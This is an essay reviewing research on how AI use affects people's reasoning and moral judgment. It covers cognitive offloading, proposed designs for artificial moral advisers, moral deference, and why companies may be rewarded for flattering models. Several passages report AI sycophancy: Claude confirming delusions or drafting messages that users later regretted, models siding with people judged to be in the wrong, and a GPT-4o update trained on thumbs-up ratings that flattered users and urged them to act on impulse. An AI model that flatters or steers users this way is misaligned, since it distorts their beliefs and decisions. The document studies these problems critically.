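Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, reports that people who used AI more had lower critical-thinking scores, and attributes this to cognitive offloading. Gerlich recruited the 666 participants through social media in Britain, and nearly half had doctorates. Their scores depended partly on how they rated their own skills. The youngest participants used AI most and scored lowest, but they had also had the least time to gain education and experience.

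The table that Gerlich cites for the link between AI use and critical thinking has no row for AI use, only rows for education, gender, occupation and age. The education figures match those in a table for a different outcome, "deep thinking activities". In a *Correction* (2025), Gerlich replaced a duplicated table and said that the conclusions were unaffected, but the corrected article still has this fault. The link may still be real, since Gerlich also ran other analyses of it, but the explanation might be that people who dislike hard thinking use AI more.

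*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025) became well known for recording the brain activity of people writing essays and for its claim that using AI builds up "cognitive debt". Liu and colleagues include it among studies limited by small samples. The brain recordings are also hard to interpret. A writer's brain may well be less active while a chatbot does some of the writing, but that alone doesn't show that the person will write or reason worse later, which researchers would have to test directly.

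### Handing judgment to Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how people use AI outside experiments. They used AI to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

Some researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. For example, someone may be deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might distort their beliefs by convincing them that the forest is only scrubland. It might distort their value judgment by pressuring them to put jobs ahead of wildlife when they care more about wildlife. Or it might distort their action by drafting a public comment that misstates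 their position, which they send because they are short of time.

A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to it. Anthropic gives approximate rates in its own summary:

| Potential distortion | What counts as severe | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
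| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | The user systematically hands moral judgments to the AI | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

These rates are low, partly because so many people use Claude for programming. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those about software. Even at these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

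Users mostly asked for this kind of help, with questions such as "am I wrong?" or "what should I say?" Claude called their partners "toxic" or wrote messages for them to send. Pushback was rare. In about 50 cases, people sent a message that Claude had drafted or coached, and they often regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions were more likely than average to get a thumbs up. Ratings were below average when users showed signs, often including regret, that their value judgments or actions had actually been distorted. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Ratings are therefore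 a poor way to detect these distortions, and a company that trains its models to get good ratings may make them more flattering.

Disempowerment potential became more common in these rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether Claude changed, people became more willing to confide in it, or different people started leaving ratings.

An AI also did the sorting, and the check on its accuracy was lenient. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale (none, mild, moderate and severe). A program that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of the human rating unless that rating was "severe", so the rates are best read as rough estimates.

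The study by Sharma and colleagues doesn't show that Claude weakened anyone's reasoning, because it defines disempowerment by what happens to people, not by what they are capable of. Disempowerment potential was more common among users who seemed dependent on Claude or were in distress, but some of them may have turned to it because they were already struggling to decide. The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't see whether the same person became less able to decide over several months.

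*Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) gives a more mixed picture from Reddit discussions, where people described using chatbots to reflect on their beliefs and rehearse difficult conversations, but also becoming dependent on them. The daughter could rehearse a conversation with her brother, but she would still have to find her own words when she called him, which is more than she would have to do to send a ready-made message.

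### When losing a skill does little harm

People have long worried about tools for thinking. Lee and colleagues mention that Socrates objected to writing, and that arithmetic teachers objected to calculators. But Sharma and colleagues don't consider a sailor disempowered if he has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars. On their account, losing a skill is disempowering only if people need that skill to see the world accurately, judge by their own values, or act on those values.

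People can also make better decisions without becoming better thinkers. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, observe that a calculator gives people the right answer by doing the mathematics for them. They would still call an AI that improved people's decisions in this way "intellectual augmentation", although it would count as truly enhancing those people only if it changed how they think.

Offloading can also free effort for harder thinking. If an AI compares the contracts of twelve care homes in a minute, a daughter choosing one for her father can spend the evening talking to him, though she may not use the time that way. Neither Bastani and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues measured what people did with the effort they saved, and people in both sets of trials had little else to do with it. A fairer test would give people a harder problem to work on while the AI handled the easy ones.

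The usual objection to handing easy work to AI is that people need practice on easy cases to handle hard ones. Lee and colleagues cite Bainbridge's argument that automation takes over routine work and leaves people out of practice for the exceptions they still have to handle. Bastani and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration recommended that pilots limit their use of autopilot so they could still fly safely when it failed. Liu and colleagues add that children need fractions and reading before they can learn algebra or critical reasoning. A child who offloads the basics may therefore never reach the harder thinking that offloading was supposed to make time for.

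Whether a lost skill matters therefore depends on what else people need it for. Students in 2023 needed mathematics to catch GPT Base's mistakes. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so this reason for practising it is now weaker. Catching an AI's mistakes is still a good reason to practise thinking about values, because people have no answer key for checking its verdicts and must rely on their own judgment.

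### From fractions to values

Neither the school trial nor Liu and colleagues' experiments tested judgments about values. But moral reasoning includes skills such as noticing a missing fact, following an argument to its conclusion and looking for an objection, and people probably can't keep these up without practice. The reading experiment and Danry and colleagues' work on divisive statements used tasks closer to moral reasoning than fractions are, and both suggest that it matters how much of the thinking an AI leaves to the user.

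*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in AI's effects between academic disciplines or between short and long interventions. This is slight evidence that the results apply to other subjects, but the analysis may have missed a real difference, and the tasks it compared involved acquiring knowledge and solving problems.

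Adults are less at risk than students in one way, because they have already learned to make moral judgments. Liu and colleagues cite a paper on "never-skilling" in medical education, where trainees who rely on AI may fail to acquire a skill. They also cite an observational study of whether experienced doctors became worse at colonoscopies after working with AI. That study is a closer comparison for most adults, but it is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. The daughter has spent her life judging what people owe one another and will go on doing so with friends and colleagues. She may choose a care home only once, so she loses little practice by using AI for that decision. A fifteen-year-old who takes every quarrel to a chatbot could lose much more.

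The trials give fairly good reason to expect that young people who ask AI for verdicts will get less practice at moral reasoning, but much weaker reason to expect that an adult's judgment will decline after a few consultations.

If the daughter's reasoning did decline, she might not notice. The students in Turkey misjudged how much they had learned even though they took an exam in the same session. No one will grade her decision, and if it turns out badly, she may not know whether poor reasoning or bad luck was the cause.

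Relying on AI can also lead people to decisions that don't reflect their own priorities, even if they reason as well as before. The answer to a fractions problem is 49/120 whoever works it out, but a decision about a parent's care can depend on what the person deciding values most. Suppose the daughter accepts an AI's view that her father's safety matters most, when on reflection she would have put his wish to stay at home first. She may not have lost any skill at moral reasoning, but her father would be in the care home because of a priority she doesn't hold.

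## Should an AI give moral verdicts or help people reach their own?

An AI may lead people to act on priorities they don't hold, depending partly on how much of the thinking its designers leave to the user. Philosophers had proposed several kinds of artificial moral adviser before chatbots became common, and they disagreed about how much of the thinking the user should do.

Suppose the woman deciding about her father finds out that he is still driving. Last week he scraped a parked car and drove off. He has made her promise to tell nobody, and without the car he would rarely leave the house. She wonders whether to report him to the licensing authority.

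### An adviser that applies the user's values

Savulescu and Maslen (2015), in *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, proposed an AI that would point out people's biases and advise them according to their own values. Klincewicz (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement*, quotes their procedure. The user chooses from a list of values, such as fairness, legality and keeping promises, and gives each a weight from 0 to 1. The AI scores each possible action on each value, from −1 if the action fully compromises the value to 1 if it fully upholds it. It then uses the weighted scores to recommend an action. With invented numbers, the daughter's case might look like this:

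| Value | Weight | Report him | Say nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not harming others | 1 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Family relationships | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| Keeping promises | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | 0 | −0.1 |

The adviser tells her to report him. If it detected that she had hardly slept, it might add that tired people tend to put too much weight on achieving the greatest overall benefit, so her current view may not match her lasting principles.

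The system can also adjust the weights to fit what the user does. Suppose she says nothing because she can't face the argument with her father. If the system infers that she cares more about family than she said, and raises that weight to 0.7, reporting him now scores −0.12 and silence −0.02. It would then recommend silence, even though she kept quiet out of cowardice.

A more serious problem is that the user's principles may be bad. Klincewicz imagines John, a white American who sees a police officer verbally abusing a Chinese person and doesn't report it. John sincerely gives fairness and benevolence the maximum weight, but he thinks Chinese people don't count. If the adviser tells him that fairness requires him to report the officer, he will explain the advice away. Galatolo and colleagues warn that such an adviser could become an echo chamber for its user's moral views.

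Savulescu and Maslen reply that people can't agree on a single account of right action, so an adviser fitted to each person preserves a variety of values and helps people act on their own values. They also say that common morality requires some objective standards, so not all values are acceptable. Klincewicz accepts that this isn't relativism, but doubts that the adviser would make John any better. He would prefer an AI that argues for a definite answer from a moral theory such as utilitarianism, and he thinks people would listen to it because they trust machines, sometimes too much. That might persuade John, but the same trust would make a bad argument persuasive too. Savulescu and Maslen's design is better suited to people who have decent values but lack the time or information to act on them.

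### An ideal observer

*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) describes a similar adviser based on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact, can hold all of them in mind at once, and is impartial, unemotional and consistent. Firth's observer makes the same judgments whoever is asking, whereas this adviser only tells users what they ought to do if they hold certain principles.

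The adviser would look up how often drivers with her father's eyesight crash and what the licensing authority does after a report. It could work out the daughter's principles by asking her about other cases, or she could choose a ready-made version, such as a Catholic or utilitarian one that experts had helped to write. It would then rank her options, perhaps including one she had missed, such as insisting that he take a driving assessment and reporting him only if he refuses. Her dread of arguing with him wouldn't affect the ranking, and neither would her loyalty to him unless she told the adviser to favour him.

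A panel of moral experts would also set "moral filters" that exclude some principles. These would stop the adviser from helping a psychopathic user become more consistent, but the apparently neutral observer would then reflect other people's moral choices. Galatolo and colleagues point out that deciding which principles are unacceptable is itself a moral position.

Giubilini and Savulescu answer that liberal societies already enforce basic principles, such as tolerance and the protection of life, without first settling what morality is. Their filters might stop the adviser from recommending killing or stealing. They accept that it would then be unreliable in the rare cases where one of these is justified, but users could ignore its advice. This answer is reasonable for killing but less helpful for the father, who might have a 1 in 500 chance of seriously injuring someone this year. Experts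 could disagree about whether tolerating that risk fails to protect life. If they decided it does, the daughter might notice only that "say nothing" was missing from her list. Publishing the filters would at least let her see why it was missing.

Whether the adviser should lack emotion is also contested. Giubilini and Savulescu see emotions mainly as quick and unreliable substitutes for calculation, although they grant that people need emotions to accept moral advice and act on it. The daughter's dread might be cowardice, but it might also be a sign that breaking the promise would be a real betrayal. An adviser that disregards her dread could miss that sign.

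They expect some of its advice to seem wrong to the user, and consider this a strength. A committed utilitarian advised to give away half her income might give a third instead, or decide that utilitarianism demands too much. Either way, she has moved towards reflective equilibrium. In *Rage against the authority machines*, however, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) suspect that people who have set up an adviser with their own values will feel that their moral work is done.

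### A Socratic assistant

Landes and colleagues prefer a design that Lara and Deckers proposed in 2020, in which the assistant questions users instead of telling them what to do. The assistant still supplies facts and points out mistakes in reasoning, but the user gives both the initial answer and the final one.

If the daughter began by saying she must keep quiet because she had promised, the assistant might ask whether she had promised never to tell anyone or only not to go behind her father's back. It might also ask whether anyone has tested his eyesight, and whether she would want a stranger's daughter to report a driver like him. She might then decide to tell her father that she will report him unless he takes an assessment, or she might still be undecided.

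Her father will want to know why she did it. If she had used Savulescu and Maslen's adviser, she could tell him that reporting scored 0 and silence scored −0.1. With Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser, she could give him crash figures and a ranking. With the Socratic assistant, she could give him her own reason, if she had found one.

Questions can also steer people. Landes and colleagues give the example "are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?", which is practically an instruction. The chatbot that secretly shifted people's moral ratings in Hong Kong also worked largely by asking questions. CONSIDER argues against its users openly, so they can at least see which way it is pushing them.

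Landes and colleagues defend questioning mainly because they think people who reach a moral conclusion for themselves understand it better, and become more motivated to act well, than people who are told what to do. They also think users don't have to trust the source of an idea they can check for themselves. In one of their examples, a colleague always jokes that a biologist's statistics are wrong. One day the joke makes the biologist check them, and she finds a mistake. But she can confirm that mistake more easily than the daughter can confirm that she has considered the right questions. Even if every question is fair, the choice of questions could lead the daughter to a particular conclusion.

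Questioning may also leave a person no wiser, since someone who has never thought about what promises are for may have no answer to give. Landes and colleagues therefore allow the assistant to make claims, such as "reporting him would break your promise but not your duty to him", as long as users treat them as something to think about. An adviser that gives a verdict with its reasons could help users think in the same way, if they examine both. Galatolo and colleagues think an adviser also has to show users good moral reasoning, and they criticize Lara and Deckers for never saying what patterns that reasoning should follow.

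### Taking someone's word for it

Moral deference means accepting a moral conclusion on someone else's word without understanding the reasons for it. The daughter would readily take an optician's word about her father's eyesight. It seems odder for her to believe she should break her promise just because someone said so, even someone reliable.

The philosopher Sarah McGrath asked in 2009 why it seems odd to defer to someone else on a moral question. She focused on "pure" cases, where a person knows all the relevant facts and defers only about what is right. If moral questions have answers and some people are better at finding them, relying on those people should be as sensible as relying on an optician. One possible explanation is that nobody can tell who the moral experts are. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, discusses several others. Perhaps there is no moral knowledge, or people can't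 pass it on by testimony. Perhaps people should use their own moral understanding, or trusting testimony damages their character.

If the problem with relying on moral experts is that people can't identify them, an AI with a proven record might solve it. But if there is no moral knowledge, an AI has no moral expertise to offer, though it could still tell people what their own principles imply.

Alison Hills argues in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that the important thing is understanding. In one of her examples, a friend tells Eleanor that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes it because she knows the friend is reliable. Eleanor may now know that it is wrong, but she can't explain why or work out what follows for leather or for an animal that died in an accident. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Moral Testimony* (2014) compares this to knowing a physics formula without understanding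 why it contains one constant and not another. According to *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*, Hills thinks a virtuous person is "her own moral compass", and someone who merely has access to a compass falls short of this.

Hills also thinks acting on deference can't have full moral worth, because the person doesn't act for the reasons that make the act right. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* attributes a similar view to McGrath.

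Paulina Sliwa defends moral testimony as no different in principle from testimony about anything else. People often ask a friend what to do because they suspect their own judgment is biased, and asking can show how much they care about acting well. The daughter has good reason to ask, since she badly wants to hear that silence is acceptable. Deference can still seem odd in particular cases, such as when someone needs a friend to tell them that cruelty is wrong, but that is because they didn't already know it.

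In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa also rejects Hills's account of understanding. She argues that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills neglects the role of first-hand experience in gaining it. Someone who has been in a crash may grasp what the father is risking in a way that no explanation from an AI could convey.

*Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) takes a position between the two. It agrees with Hills that understanding matters and that testimony gives people at best knowledge, not understanding. It argues that relying on testimony is therefore often less than ideal, but that it doesn't follow that people would understand more if they ignored it. A student who has seen the answer to a mathematics problem can still work out why it is right, and may find this easier than working without the answer.

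Hills and Sliwa differ partly over what moral thinking is for. If it is for becoming a good person, the daughter deciding whether to report her father's driving loses something by deferring to advice, even when the advice is right. But a cyclist her father might hit has little reason to care whether she understands why she should report him, as long as she does.

### When millions consult the same adviser

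Landes and colleagues explain that Fileva (2022) gives a different reason for caution in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*. Fileva argues that people often, though not always, owe it to their community to use their own moral judgment. Someone who simply follows a priest, a parent or a philosopher leaves others to notice when that authority is wrong.

This argument is stronger when the authority is an AI with millions of users. Suppose 100,000 people a year ask friends about a parent who shouldn't be driving, and 2% get bad advice. The friends' mistakes will differ, and other friends will often object to them. An AI that was wrong equally often would also give 2,000 people bad advice, but it might make the same mistake each time, such as giving too much weight to promises. Anyone who asked it for a second opinion would probably get the same mistake again.

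An adviser fitted to each user's values would reduce this uniformity but not remove it. Users choose their own weights, but in the table above, the system assigned reporting her father a score of −0.6 for family relationships. If it assigns the same score for every family, it determines much of the answer for all of them.

Accountability is also less clear when the advice comes from an AI. A friend who gives the daughter bad advice has to face her afterwards. If an AI gives it, she may say she did what the AI told her, and the company may say the decision was hers. Erler and Müller add that a company could design an adviser to favour its own interests or those of its business partners. They suggest certifying advisers, as Norway has begun to do in finance, and requiring a detailed justification for each recommendation. An examiner could test whether an adviser gets its facts and logic right,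 but would have to take a moral position to judge whether it gives promises the right weight.

The hardest problem is that nobody has an independent way to check whether an adviser's moral judgments are reliable. Giubilini and Savulescu discuss a version of this called the "bootstrapping problem", in which a user who judges the adviser by the principles she gave it will tend to approve of its answers. They reply that people can assess an external system more easily than their own character, and that surprising advice would make users reconsider their principles, but they admit this doesn't fully solve the problem. Outcomes don't settle whether a moral judgment was right either. If the daughter says nothing and her father drives for three years without an accident, she may still have been wrong to let him take the risk.

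*Limitations of Computational Morality* points out that proposals for artificial moral experts assume that moral expertise exists and that developers can build it into a machine. It adds that this assumption still needs examination. Human advisers are hard to check too, but the daughter can see how a friend treats her own parents, which is some evidence of whether the friend's advice is worth following.

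### Moral deskilling

A reliable adviser could still leave its users worse at moral thinking. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls this moral deskilling. As Landes and colleagues describe her 2015 argument, people become good at moral judgment through practice, which has to include working out which features of a situation matter. If a machine does this for them, they practise less and their skill declines. GPS can replace map reading because map reading is only a means of getting somewhere. Vallor thinks moral skill is valuable in itself because it is part of having a good character, so no other skill can make up for losing it.

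The last step is the most open to dispute. Someone who values moral skill only for the good decisions it produces would accept losing it if an AI reliably made better decisions. The earlier causal claim, that relying on a machine reduces skill, has some support from trials in mathematics and reading, but those trials didn't test moral judgment.

One reply is that people already get help with moral questions. They ask friends about quarrels and clergy about marriage, and doctors take hard cases to ethics committees. Few people think such advice has made them morally helpless, so it isn't obvious why advice from an AI would.

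Vallor's defenders can answer that these arrangements also give people practice. The daughter's friend will ask her for advice next month, and a doctor who takes a case to a committee usually has to present it and answer questions. An AI doesn't need its users' advice, and it is available every time they feel unsure. The reply to Vallor therefore works best for people who consult AI occasionally and argue with it a little, as they would with a thoughtful friend.

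People can also learn by watching a superior reasoner. Landes and colleagues cite research in which professional Go players improved after studying how AI plays, and suggest that AI might similarly show people new ways of thinking about moral problems. But people can't test a moral idea from an AI the way a Go player can test a new idea, by seeing whether it wins, so they need their existing moral skill to judge whether it is an improvement.

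### Advice and authority

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about the larger question of whether people should hand decisions to AI altogether. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for the news site Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Her sources for this were unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions. She also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI, but that people would want to stay in charge in many other cases, even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted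 people to have agency over the future.

Amodei replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He distinguished letting AI govern society, which he opposes, from letting it complete a task such as driving a car. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) adds that he accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Axios stood by its report.

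Amodei's and Altman's public positions are closer than the argument implies, since both reject handing society over to AI. It is harder to say where completing a task ends and governing begins. A self-driving car that takes the father to the shops completes a task, and would solve his daughter's problem, while an AI that set the rules for who may drive would be governing. If the licensing authority used an AI to decide which drivers lose their licences, the AI would be applying existing rules to one driver at a time, but it might also have to judge how much danger to others justifies confining an old man to his house.

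Mills reports that supporters of handing decisions over to AI cite self-driving cars. They say that once statistics show AI drives more safely, it is logical for people to drive far less. This argument works for driving because nearly everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better. But people must decide how to weigh safety against independence before anyone can measure whether an AI makes better licensing decisions.

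The philosophical dispute about deference is mostly about advice, which the daughter is free to ignore. Authority is different because the licensing decision would bind her father whether or not he agreed with it. Even an AI with excellent moral judgment would need a legitimate source for that authority, and Amodei says that society should never give up legitimacy for efficiency. But advice can turn into authority without anyone deciding it should. If an official had to approve 200 of the AI's recommendations a day and never rejected one, the AI would in practice be deciding who could drive.

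### When is deference defensible?

On Sliwa's premises, people may defer to an AI in the same circumstances as they may defer to a person. They need good reason to think the adviser is reliable on the question, and some reason to prefer its judgment to their own. The daughter's wish to avoid a quarrel gives her a reason to prefer the AI's judgment. She is most likely to have good reason to think it reliable when the facts nearly settle the matter, for example if her father has failed an eye test and still wants to drive at night. She is least likely to when well-informed people disagree, as they might about whether to put his safety ahead of his wish to stay at home. So even someone who sees nothing wrong with moral testimony has little reason yet to defer to an AI on contested questions.

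Someone who agrees with Hills could accept deference as a stopgap. If the father has taken a sleeping pill and is looking for his car keys, his daughter can follow an AI's advice to hide them and work out her reasons afterwards. Deferring is much harder to defend when she has a month to decide, or when it becomes a habit. She could still ask the AI for arguments and objections, which might help her understand the question for herself.

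On Fileva's premises, it also matters how many other people defer. One tired daughter who takes an AI's word does little harm to her community's moral judgment. But if most families took the same AI's word about their parents, she would have a reason to think the question through herself, even if the AI had a good record, because somebody has to be able to notice when it is wrong.

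## Will people use these tools, and will companies build them?

Many people already ask AI for personal advice, but they can get it from general chatbots that nobody designed for reflection. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic used AI to sort about 639,000 conversations with Claude from March and April 2026, each from a different user. In about 6% of them, the user asked what to do in their own life. More than half of these conversations were about health or work, 12% were about relationships and 11% about money.

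The share of ChatGPT messages that seek advice depends heavily on what counts as advice. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts 49% of messages in a category called "asking". But OpenAI (2026) defines this category to include requests for information, so a question about a care home's visiting hours would count. Messages about relationships or personal reflection made up only 1.9%, according to ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for*. ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day (UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*), so 1.9% is about 48 million a day. By August 2026, more than a billion people used ChatGPT, and "asking" was still the largest category outside work (OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026)).

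Microsoft found something similar for its chatbot, Copilot. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ranked the purposes of 37.5 million conversations. Advice came second, behind searching for information, though the advice category also covers feedback, emotional support and brainstorming. Conversations about religion and philosophy moved up the rankings late at night. Costa-Gomes and Spielman (2025) add that advice-seeking rose over the year, especially on personal subjects.

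Huang and colleagues report that Reddit users who turn to chatbots for support like that a chatbot is always available, doesn't judge them and won't feel burdened. But people can want advice without wanting help to reflect. If the woman deciding about her father asks Claude whether to accept the care home's offer, Anthropic counts her as seeking guidance whether she wants questions to think through or a verdict. Many people may prefer to let the AI do the thinking. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports that more than half of about 250,000 conversations involved delegating consequential tasks to Claude, though these tasks included programming.

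Dedicated reflection tools have had far fewer users in published trials. Reflecti-Mate and CONSIDER, for example, had fewer than 100 between them. Researchers recruited or invited the participants, so the numbers don't show how many people would look for such a tool themselves or still be using it a month later.

### Why flattery can pay better

Suppose two companies each offer the daughter an assistant. She tells both assistants that she plans to tell her father a permanent move is a two-week stay. The first says she is a devoted daughter and the plan is kind. The second asks how her father will feel when he finds out.

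She gives the first reply a thumbs up and closes the second without rating it. Both companies can see this immediately, and within a month they also know whether she came back and renewed her subscription. If the second reply helped her, the benefit might be that her father still trusts her the following spring. The company is unlikely to hear about it, and even if she wrote to say so, nobody would know what she would have done without the question.

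A small difference in how many users stay each month can become large over a year. Suppose an assistant that flatters users and one that questions them each start with 1,000 users. The flattering one keeps 90% of its users each month and the questioning one keeps 88%. After a year, the first has about 282 users and the second about 216. A company choosing on this evidence would pick the flattering assistant, even if no one there had decided to mislead customers.

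People may also use a good reflection tool less over time, because they stop asking about a question once they have settled it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up, and describes this as deeper use. But the increase could come from people finding more good uses for ChatGPT or from people becoming unable to make decisions without it.

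### Do people prefer an AI that flatters them?

Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon tested this in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do, counting only replies that took a clear side. Human advisers answering ordinary requests for advice endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The paper reports that the models' average was "48% higher", apparently meaning percentage points.

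Another test used 2,000 Reddit posts about disputes in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models took the poster's side in 51% of cases. These tests ran between March and August 2025 on models that companies have since replaced.

In the experiment closest to ordinary use, Cheng and colleagues had 800 Americans each discuss a real conflict from their own life with GPT-4o for eight rounds. They randomly gave each person either a version instructed to treat the person's conduct as reasonable and morally acceptable or one instructed to treat it as unreasonable and unacceptable. People who got the approving version rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were. They were also half a point less willing to apologise, put things right or change their own behaviour.

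In two other experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute, read a single reply and then wrote to the other person. About 75% of those who read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read an approving one. Participants who were told that a human had written the reply trusted it more than those who were told it came from an AI, but it influenced them no more.

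In the live conversations, people rated the approving version's answers about 9% higher and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. This supports the worry about incentives, but it is weaker evidence of a preference than it sounds, because each person used and rated only one version, and the researchers didn't check whether anyone would have come back.

Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering AI with one instructed to condemn the user. A good reflection assistant would do neither. The researchers didn't include a neutral version, partly because people often read neutral replies as approval. So the experiments show that people like approval more than disapproval, but not whether they like it more than a good question. Ming's forecasting study comes closer to testing that, and its users were very dissatisfied with the AI that withheld answers.

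Being less willing to apologise is also not always bad. In the imagined disputes, Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong, but the researchers heard only one side of the real disputes, and some of those participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o that flattered them excessively, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company's own tests had given some warning of the flattery.

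OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, several reward signals score the model's replies, and the model becomes more likely to write the kind that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

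Before OpenAI launched the update, the model did well on the standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off. None of the evaluations specifically measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI already had a written rule against sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that it was worrying to see OpenAI release a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it wanted. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. It also said it would test models for sycophancy before release and let behaviour problems block a launch even when user tests went well. These changes are sensible, but measuring long-term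 satisfaction may not reveal sycophancy, because people can be satisfied with flattery for years.

Some users were very attached to GPT-4o. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, they protested, and the company soon restored it for paying customers. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. By then only 0.1% of users chose it each day (Engadget's *OpenAI has officially retired the controversial GPT-4o model*), but free users no longer had the option. More than 20,000 people signed petitions about the removal. The Decoder quotes Sam Altman as saying that some users loved the model while it caused others harm.

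The customers were not necessarily asking for flattery. The model they campaigned for was not the version OpenAI had withdrawn in April, and they may have valued its warmth or simply been used to it. Still, the episode shows that a company will reverse a decision when paying customers are upset about losing a personality they like. A reflection assistant that mostly asks awkward questions is unlikely to have such loyal defenders.

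Anthropic has also tried to reduce sycophancy. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of the conversations in which people asked Claude for guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when the user pushed back, compared with 9% otherwise. Anthropic trained new models on practice scenarios based on the kinds of pushback that had led to sycophancy. It then tested the models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier ones had been sycophantic. In those about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6.

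Claude did the grading, and Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training. Still, the improvement is evidence that a company can reduce flattery when it tries. The report doesn't cover whether users rated the less flattering model lower or used it less, and a competitor would want to know that before doing the same.

### Reasons to build them anyway

Companies sometimes offer tools that withhold what the user asked for. In 2025, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT, Google added guided learning to Gemini, and Anthropic added a learning mode to Claude. All three use questions and hints to lead students towards an answer.

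About 10% of ChatGPT messages ask for tutoring or teaching, so there is plenty of demand for help with learning. But this figure doesn't show how many of those users turned on study mode, or whether they learned more. In the school trial in Turkey, GPT Tutor's hints didn't improve exam results. A student with homework due in an hour can leave study mode and ask for the answer.

Study modes may be easier to sell than a reflection coach because the person who pays for them is often not the person who uses them. A school or parent wants the student to learn, even if the student would prefer to finish quickly. People using a reflection coach would have to buy it themselves, despite finding it uncomfortable to use.

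Some organisations have a financial reason to want a tool that disagrees with people. Forethought points to firms that want to avoid a particular type of costly mistake, such as a bad trade at a finance company. If a tool costs $50,000 a year and prevents one $1 million mistake every ten years, it saves the firm twice its price. The firm can also check its records to see whether such mistakes become rarer. However, it would be paying to protect its own money, so a bank might buy a tool that flags an extra zero in a trader's order but would have less reason to buy one that questions whether he should be making this kind of trade at all.

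Accuracy can also improve a company's reputation. OpenAI withdrew its update within days, even though the people who tested it had liked it, and Anthropic now publishes its models' sycophancy rates. But a fault only hurts a company's reputation if people notice it. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants called the AI "objective" or "fair" about as often when it flattered them as when it criticised them. Someone outside the company therefore has to measure the fault, as Coefficient Giving hoped its grantees would. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces will be enough, and suggest that regulators require tests for sycophancy before a model is released.

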